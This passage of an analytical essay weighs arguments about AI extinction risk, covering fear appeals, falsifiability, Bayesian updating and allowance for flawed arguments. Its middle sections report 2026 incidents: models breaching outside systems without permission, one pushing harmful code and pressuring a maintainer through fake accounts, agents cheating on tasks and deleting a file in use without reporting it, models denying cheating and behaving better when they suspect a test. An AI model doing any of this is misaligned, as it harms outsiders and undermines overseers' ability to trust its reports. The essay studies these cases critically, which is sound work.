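| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and some would have appeared to succeed by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction claim. Its P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The one clear result, in the first row, is in the opposite direction. In the third experiment, people also thought AI was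 more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. But participants read five items in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what weeks of front-page coverage would do. They also measured what ordinary people think, while Lennard's complaint is largely about what executives choose to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. If a parliamentary committee spent all its limited time on superintelligence, data centres might escape scrutiny even if voters were as worried about them as before. That would be a good reason for the committee to divide its time differently,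 but not a reason to think superintelligence is any safer.

### When fear is a reason and when it isn't

An appeal to fear is an attempt to win agreement by frightening people. It is a fallacy when fear replaces evidence. A salesman commits the fallacy if he sells an alarm by describing a burglary in horrible detail without knowing how many burglaries there are in the street. A police officer who tells the residents that thieves have broken into six houses since Monday may frighten them more, but the break-ins are evidence that they are at risk.

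One way to test an alarming speech is to take out the frightening words and see what evidence is left. Clark tells his audience that they are "guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real". That holds only if the creature is real, which is what he was supposed to show. Without that line, the speech still has the burning boat, tests in which a new model showed more signs of awareness of its situation, and Clark's observation that AI was writing parts of the software used to build its successors. These support the view that developers don't fully control what they make, but they don't establish that AI threatens extinction. Clark says only that he can't rule out an AI someday wanting to decide its own design.

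Fear can still be a reasonable response to evidence, even when the danger is improbable. Most people would be afraid to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and they would be right. So strong fear doesn't indicate a high probability. A reader who feels sick after a chapter about the end of the world has learned how bad the outcome would be, but not how likely it is.

Critics of frightening language sometimes object to a claim's effects instead of showing that it is false. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Whether a narrative is constructive depends on its effects, not on whether it is true. The contrast with "actual risks" assumes that existential risk isn't one of them, which is the point in dispute, and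 calmer wording wouldn't have supplied the missing argument.

A calm speaker may have checked the danger and found nothing. They may also not have thought about it much, or may be selling something that frightened people wouldn't buy. Calm is evidence of safety only if speakers are noticeably calmer when things are safe, and on this subject there is no record of past cases to show whether they are. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the same calculation would have been just as sound if they had been panicking when they did it.

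The public's calm is no better a guide to the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They attribute this partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and underestimating exponential growth. Both tendencies would keep people fairly calm about superintelligence even if it were as dangerous as MIRI believes.

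## Testing whether the claim is more than speculation

A speaker's motives and tone don't show whether there is any evidence for the extinction claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the most developed case that there is none. The three wrote it for Mechanize, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced as a company dedicated to automating all work, so they stood to lose from any halt to AI. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who ran the Stick Contest.) The paper criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they consider the closest thing to a standard case for doom.

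They ask for less evidence than many critics do, and write that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, so that people can test it before a superintelligence exists.

### Parables and examples

Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter that should explain why training produces the wrong aims has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real networks. A parable can explain how something might happen, but it isn't evidence that it does, because its author decides how it ends. A LessWrong user called S.K. replied point by point, starting with a summary of each chapter as a few plain claims. The summary shows that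 the book contains an argument as well as stories, but it doesn't supply the missing research.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in their online appendix. It includes models that, in invented scenarios, blackmailed people or chose to let someone die, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. They say this is what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is rare and thoroughly human, pointing out that Hitler was a person.

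S.K. points to a ChatGPT model that kept bringing up spirals, a behavior that is hard to trace to any human motive. S.K. adds that nobody tricked Grok into its outburst, which apparently followed a careless instruction from its own developers not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Whether an AI's drives are human or alien matters less than either side suggests. The extinction argument requires the AI to have goals that its makers did not intend and that leave out human survival, and many people have had such goals. A commenter under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent person would also be a serious danger. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. This challenges Yudkowsky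 and Soares, who favour enhancing human intelligence, but not someone who would trust neither superintelligent humans nor such AIs.

### A theory that fits any observation

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be false. The book's title is falsifiable, because a superintelligence built with today's methods that left people alive would refute it. The extinction claim is harder to refute, since a 30% chance of disaster is compatible with everyone surviving. But in both cases, the evidence would come too late to help anybody. Barnett and colleagues therefore call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that it makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence.

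Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train these models repeatedly until they sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. Their example is a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the poisoning idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

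The cookie example is persuasive because people have long experience of coworkers. In an office that fired anyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be poor evidence of generosity, though still not evidence of poison. AI models are more like the staff of that office, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the narrow point that good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims.

It can't be no evidence at all, though, if bad behaviour is to count against the models. By the law of total probability, anyone who would become more worried on seeing an AI blackmail someone must become a little less worried on seeing one that had the chance and didn't. The two need not count equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with the wrong aims behaves well in 90% of tests and a model with the right aims behaves well in 99%. A bad result multiplies the odds that the aims are wrong by 0.10/0.01,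 which is 10. A good result multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. It would take about 24 good results to cancel a bad one:

> 10 × (0.90/0.99)^24 ≈ 1

At that rate, millions of harmless conversations would settle the matter in favour of Barnett and colleagues, but only if each was a separate test. If a model has learned to behave well in ordinary conversation, another million conversations add almost no evidence to the first thousand. S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so even one with that goal would gain nothing by trying. This is a fair explanation of why nobody has caught a model plotting, but it also means that defenders of the theory should name some other behaviour that they expect from present models and their opponents don't.

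Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both. A common defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner at chess without predicting any of the moves. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has already beaten so many opponents. Superintelligence has no such record, so the defence shows only that a theory that predicts nothing about the middle could still be right about the end.

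### Evolution and gradient descent

Since Yudkowsky and Soares can't point to a superintelligence, much of their case depends on comparing training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because of how networks are trained. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats this many times.

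Natural selection has no such fine control. It can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain does and none of what an animal learns during its life. Evolution is therefore like building a machine that will later train a network, so it wouldn't be surprising if the network had odd habits. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like the learning that happens within a human brain. A child raised in a society where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to think so too.

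This is a good objection to using evolution as the main evidence, because MIRI's own researchers concede that the parallel is loose, and a loose parallel can't support near-certainty. The lending example is weaker, and S.K. counters it with extramarital sex, which people have continued to have in societies that condemned it. Upbringing often teaches people what to say about a rule more effectively than it gets them to follow it.

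Finer control also makes it easier to get a network's output right, but it doesn't remove MIRI's other worry, that a network with the wrong aims can still produce the right output. That argument doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution, but it shows only that training *may* leave the wrong aims in place. How often this happens is an empirical question about real networks.

### Whether there is only one try

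Even if training does sometimes produce the wrong aims, engineers could still find and correct the faults, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work, because people can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work at the first attempt on an AI strong enough to do so.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. They think people would learn from what went wrong in that period. They say this is already happening, because OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, noticed problems and patched them.

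Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with an analogy. If people enslaved baby dragons, it wouldn't much matter how fast the dragons grew, because the adults would one day act together and burn their owners. Barnett and colleagues correctly object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make them safer. The analogy's serious point is that anything clever enough to know it would lose a fight has a reason to wait, so a long middle period teaches people about an AI's faults only if the AI shows them.

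*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a more detailed reason to expect a middle period. It splits a sudden takeover into six conditions. In brief, a superintelligence must exist, have the knowledge it needs or get it quickly, and quickly turn that knowledge into control; the knowledge and control must together be enough for a catastrophe; and the superintelligence must quickly misuse them. "Quickly" means within a couple of weeks at most. Luuk thinks the knowledge condition is the least likely to hold, because learning new things about the physical world takes experiments, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

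To put a number on this, Luuk models a researcher who picks hypotheses to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random, in which case a fraction r of the choices are productive. The chance that a pick is productive is therefore:

> β + (1 − β) × r

If β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances of choosing a productive hypothesis are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast. With these values of β, it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive hypotheses are. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

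The ceiling of nine comes from setting the ordinary researcher's β at 0.1. Luuk's simulations also include a researcher with a β of 0.0009, and compared with that researcher, the ceiling is 1,000. No researcher in the model can invent a quicker experiment, though a superintelligence might be good at that. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. So the model supports only the conclusion that a takeover that depended on new physical inventions would probably take longer than a fortnight. It isn't evidence against a slow takeover, which would give people more tries only if they noticed it.

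### What theory can show in advance

Barnett and colleagues end by comparing the book to theology because they think it develops elaborate theories about ideal, all-powerful beings, supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning, explains its concepts through allegory and leads up to the end of the world. Most of these features have no bearing on whether the thesis is true. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also be talking about the end of the world and offering a stark choice between deflecting the asteroid and dying, but other astronomers could look for it. The comparison with theology therefore adds nothing to the earlier complaint that nobody can test the theory.

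MIRI doesn't seem to have answered the essay by Barnett and colleagues directly, but others have. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter reasoned that if a person can work out how a model could deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry that a cleverer model will too, even if present models can't. The commenter also complained that when researchers do demonstrate the behaviour, critics dismiss the result as a toy, although it was meant only to show that the behaviour is possible.

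This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on direct evidence. If people could believe in a danger only after it had happened, every warning would come too late, and nobody could ever believe in a danger that kills everyone. The physicists who worried in 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere had only theory to rely on.

But their theory of nuclear reactions had already passed many laboratory tests. That is roughly the standard Barnett and colleagues propose, so the reply doesn't refute them. A logical argument can show that a disaster is possible, but the disaster's probability depends on facts about how training works, and researchers can study some of those facts in existing models.

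### How to turn the warning into a test

"AI will turn against us" is too vague to test, but parts of it can be made precise. A reader can do this in four steps:

1. Choose one step of the argument that present systems could provide evidence about, and write down the claim it makes and the best rival claim.
2. Write down what each claim predicts, preferably before looking at any results and in words its supporters would accept.
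3. Cross out anything that both claims predict.
4. Compare what is left with the results, and lower the credence of whichever claim did worse.

For the step about wrong goals, one claim is that training yields unintended aims that developers can hide but not remove. Its rival is that developers patch the problems by iteration, as Barnett and colleagues expect. Here is one way to write out the predictions:

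| Question about present models | Training yields unintended aims | Iteration patches the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Do models harm outsiders to finish a task? | Yes, even after developers know about the fault | Sometimes, but rarely once developers know |
| Do newer models behave better? | Mainly when they suspect a test | Also when they don't |
| Do models from different developers differ much? | Not much, since training methods are similar | Yes, depending on how hard each has tried |
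| Does suppressing one fault bring out another? | Often | Seldom |

Because this table was written after the results were out, its author could easily have bent the predictions to fit, so it deserves less trust than a forecast made in advance. The two claims can also both be partly true. But the table still commits its author to saying which results would count against each side.

### What the tests of 2026 found

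**Harm to outsiders.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

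After finding the fourth case, which an earlier search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the review found nothing else as bad. This is reassuring, but four in 481 million isn't a reliable estimate of how often models misbehave, because in most of those transcripts the model probably couldn't reach an outside system. Another limitation is that a Claude model was checking the work of other Claude models.

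The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so ten in 122 isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

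A charitable explanation is that the model thought none of it was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on bad grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad. So the charitable explanation explains at most some of the behaviour.

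In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the fault on its own security failings and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both model problems in documents about earlier models. The developers knew about these problems but had not yet patched them, which fits the first claim better than its rival.

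In October, AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, which is what iteration predicts. But they were also more likely to say that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

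This row of the table is the most important because the two claims differ most here, and it is unresolved. Researchers could look only at the runs in which a newer model does not mention that it might be in a test. If it behaves better in those runs too, that would be good but not conclusive evidence for iteration, since a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

**Differences between developers.** The best evidence for iteration comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting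 it. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives some of the higher rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
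| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, and the rates for Google's three models differ widely. If cheating were an unavoidable product of modern training, the rates should be much closer together, so something the developers do makes a large difference. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on the answers, but a model that recognises it is being tested might still score well without being more honest elsewhere.

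*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the strictest warning, four cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from one method to another. This looks like the first claim's prediction that faults change form, but a warning is a much lighter remedy than retraining, so it is weak evidence about what retraining could do.

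Iteration also depends on people noticing the faults. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models AISI tested had cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Developers can still catch a model that lies about cheating if they read the record of what it did.

How much petty cheating matters is also debatable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause bigger trouble when more is at stake. Plenty of people who cheat at cards would never rob a bank, but there is some evidence of this pattern in AI. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

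These results should make a reader more confident both that training still gives models aims their makers did not intend and that developers can make the bad behaviour much rarer.

### Ranking risks by their evidence

Another response to the lack of direct evidence is to set the extinction claim aside and deal with risks that people can already see. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, proposes ranking risks in two levels. Level 1 covers observable risks, such as lost jobs, biased software and the concentration of power in a few companies. Level 2 covers speculative risks, including misaligned superintelligence and AI that keeps improving itself. El Louadi wants governments to concentrate on Level 1.

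The ranking measures how much evidence there is for a risk, not how dangerous it is. An office that ranked its risks this way would put stolen pens above fire if it had lost many pens and never had a fire. To decide what to do, people need to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. That product can be large even when there is little evidence for the risk, because the harm would be so great or because nobody has been able to look for evidence.

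Some entries also seem to be on the wrong level. El Louadi's main figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. He puts the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the right aims on Level 1, as an ordinary engineering problem, but misaligned superintelligence on Level 2. If misaligned superintelligence would result from that difficulty, then some of the evidence for the speculative risk, such as the incidents of 2026, is already on the observable level.

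El Louadi does argue that the speculative risks are unlikely as well as unseen. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and El Louadi reasons that sixty years without one should lower our belief in it. The principle is right, since absence counts as evidence when the thing would probably have appeared by now. But Good was writing about machines that could design better machines than people can, and no computer came close to that for nearly all of those sixty years, so both Good and his critics would have expected no explosion in 1985, for example.

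El Louadi's evidence from recent years is more relevant. He writes that by November 2025, people had designed every important advance in AI, and research spending had grown nearly fivefold while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The first point is evidence that an intelligence explosion had not already begun. The test scores are weaker evidence, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models get close to that limit.

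The ranking is still useful for deciding which problems people know how to work on. Better tests and containment would have helped with the incidents of 2026, whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and governments can design rules for them now. El Louadi's worry that governments can't design rules for a machine that doesn't exist is true of some other rules.

### How far evidence about present models carries over

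The 2026 tests are mostly evidence about one of the extinction claim's four steps, the one about wrong goals. They are not direct evidence about the claim as a whole, because nobody has a superintelligence to test. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. This shows that people can stop current models, but it is little evidence about whether they could stop a much stronger one.

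A reader can allow for this by estimating how likely it is that a finding carries over. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would have dangerous aims, and sees reassuring results that would lower this to 20% if present models were a perfect guide. If there is only an even chance that they are any guide at all, the new figure should be:

> 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

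By the same reasoning, alarming results that would have raised the figure to 80% should raise it only to 65%. People can easily apply the discount to one kind of result and forget it for the other. Barnett and colleagues treat the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as real-world evidence about making AI safe, but think a model's strange response to a hostile prompt shows little about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do roughly the reverse.

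It can be right to discount some results more than others if there is a reason. An AI with bad aims that expected people to be watching would have a motive to behave well and none to behave badly, so good behaviour in today's models may be weaker evidence about a superintelligence than bad behaviour is. But the models in the 2026 incidents made no secret plans to wait until they were stronger. They did harm clumsily, where people could catch them, which suggests that for now developers are seeing many of the faults. A superintelligence would be better at recognising a test and would have options that no present model has. It might also understand much better what people want from it. Today's results will apply less the more developers change their methods before building it.

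Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, was working at Google DeepMind by November 2026, when he discussed these questions with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. He thought it was too early to pause AI development, but agreed with Kokotajlo that either probability was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

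The 20% covers only how soon such machines might arrive and how fast they might improve, not the risk of extinction. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how such machines would treat people, and about how much it matters that most present AIs seem fairly nice. Erdil predicted that AIs in 2027 could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. Anyone can check those predictions in a year, but they are only about what AI will be able to do. The disagreement about how it would treat people will probably take longer to settle.

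## Estimating the risk when any argument may be wrong

People have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone knows how it would treat them, so they need some estimate of the risk. Convincing arguments sometimes turn out to be wrong, and an estimate has to allow for that rather than simply repeat the most convincing argument's figure.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to estimate a risk when the argument about it may be wrong. Its main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The paper deals with arguments that such a disaster is practically impossible, but the same method works on arguments that a disaster is practically certain.

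### The chance of a hidden flaw

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. The people who make the argument can tell us only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if they have made no mistake. We want P(X), and the law of total probability connects the two:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and sees only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe unlikely and gives it one chance in a thousand. Then:

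> P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, because journals retract a paper only when the mistake is serious and other scientists notice it.

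An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin had an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model neglected one of the reactions, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C are the statements that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough, then:

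> P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

This checklist is useful for arguments about superintelligence, where arithmetic errors are the smallest concern. The theory includes general claims about how training shapes a network's aims. The model applies those claims to the machines that companies will actually build, and the critic with the football stadium objected to this step. A reader who gives the theory a 50% chance of being adequate, the model a 50% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct should give the whole argument only about a 25% chance of being sound.

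### The collider safety reports

The fears about colliders began with an earlier machine near New York, which physicists had speculated might produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis in 1999 used evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature, to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is far higher than two in a billion.

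The reasoning had a gap. It took the Earth's long survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the machine had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the gap turned out to be harmless, though nobody knew that when the machine was switched on.

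The Large Hadron Collider raised a different worry, that it would make a black hole. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999, physicists announced that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. Two years later, two teams showed that the new collider might, under certain assumptions. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate almost at once, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. CERN commissioned another analysis, which appeared in 2008. Johnson notes that nearly everyone qualified to judge the collider's safety had some connection to the experiment, though he doesn't conclude that the collider is dangerous.

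Ord and colleagues thought the 2008 analysis was much better than its predecessors because it did not depend on a single argument. It argued that black holes should evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to, and that even neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If the arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments from the same branch of physics are unlikely to be fully independent, but a second argument still helps if it could be sound even when the first is flawed.

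Ord and colleagues still wanted more work done before the collider started. If it destroyed the Earth, at least 6.5 billion people would die. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the physics, the probability of disaster must be below about 0.00000015. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified such a low figure. The collider has since run without causing a disaster. This doesn't refute them, because even if the risk had been one in a million, a disaster would have been very unlikely.

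### Doubting alarming and reassuring arguments alike

Now take an argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 95% if the argument is sound, but a sceptical reader gives it only a 5% chance of being sound. The total depends on the risk that remains if the argument fails. If the reader puts that at 5%:

> 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

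If the reader puts it at 0.1%:

> 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 4.8%

Two readers can therefore agree that the argument is very probably wrong and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of two. The ratio between their estimates grows as they trust the argument less. If both cut their trust to 0.5%, their totals fall to about 5.5% and 0.6%, so the first is about nine times the second. Further attacks on the argument could never bring the first reader below 5%, so a critic would do better to ask why that reader puts the risk at 5% even if the argument is wrong.

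One reader might think some risk remains even if the argument is wrong, either because of other dangers, such as people misusing a superintelligence, or because they suspect that making something far cleverer than ourselves is hazardous whether or not any particular theory is right. Another might answer that without the argument there is no more reason to fear superintelligence than any other powerful machine. They can't settle this by examining the argument again. Nor can they use the median from the researcher survey as the remaining risk, because many respondents had presumably heard the argument and taken it into account, so the argument would be counted twice.

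Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. But he says a non-expert who finishes their book as pessimistic as they are is probably making an error, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book.

The formula is just as hard on comforting arguments. Suppose someone argues that engineers will add safeguards as AI improves, so that the risk is only 0.1%. A reader trusts the argument at 90% and thinks the risk would be 10% if it were unsound:

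> 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 1.1%

This reader found the reassuring argument convincing but should still accept a risk of 1.1%, eleven times the argument's estimate of 0.1%. Allowing for error in an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. The alarming argument's estimate of 95% is 950 times the reassuring argument's, but after both readers allow for error, their estimates are 9.5% and 1.1%, less than nine times apart.

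Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong makes little difference to moderate estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, and the risk would also be around 10% if the argument were wrong, doubting the argument barely changes the estimate. Someone whose 10% already allows for possible mistakes shouldn't adjust it for the same mistakes again.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own paper may be wrong. In their first example, they raised a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that this was a mistake, the estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

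### Multiplying the stages

The argument for extinction has several steps, so it seems natural to estimate the probability of each and multiply. If five steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^5, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. A person can therefore find every step likely and still reasonably think that disaster probably won't happen.

A philosophy blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book put the risk much lower by considering five ways in which humanity might escape. Harms sets them out in a reply to the review:

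| Way of escaping | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives them safe enough aims | 70% |
| Researchers find better methods that do | 70% |
| People catch a dangerous AI in time and shut it down | 60% |
| A superintelligence could not defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger considered even this an insane risk. The result is very sensitive to the individual probabilities. Raising each of the three middle ones by twenty percentage points, which few people could argue against with much confidence, would increase the total to about 11%.

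In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against this kind of calculation. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied these to get about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Trump's success in the first four stages had shown that the original picture of the race was wrong. Yudkowsky thinks it is very hard to imagine in advance how much such a surprise should change the later estimates.

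A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are three safeguards against a dangerous AI. Alignment is either hard, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, or easy, in which case each has a 10% chance, and both possibilities are equally likely. Each safeguard, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives 0.5^3, or 12.5%. The correct answer is:

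> 0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 = 36.5%

If the first safeguard fails, alignment is probably hard, so the second will probably fail too. The blogger knew this and tried to estimate each chance assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts the adjustments were large enough, because the blogger defended the figures by taking an outside view of each step, and an outside view is not much use once several surprising things have happened.

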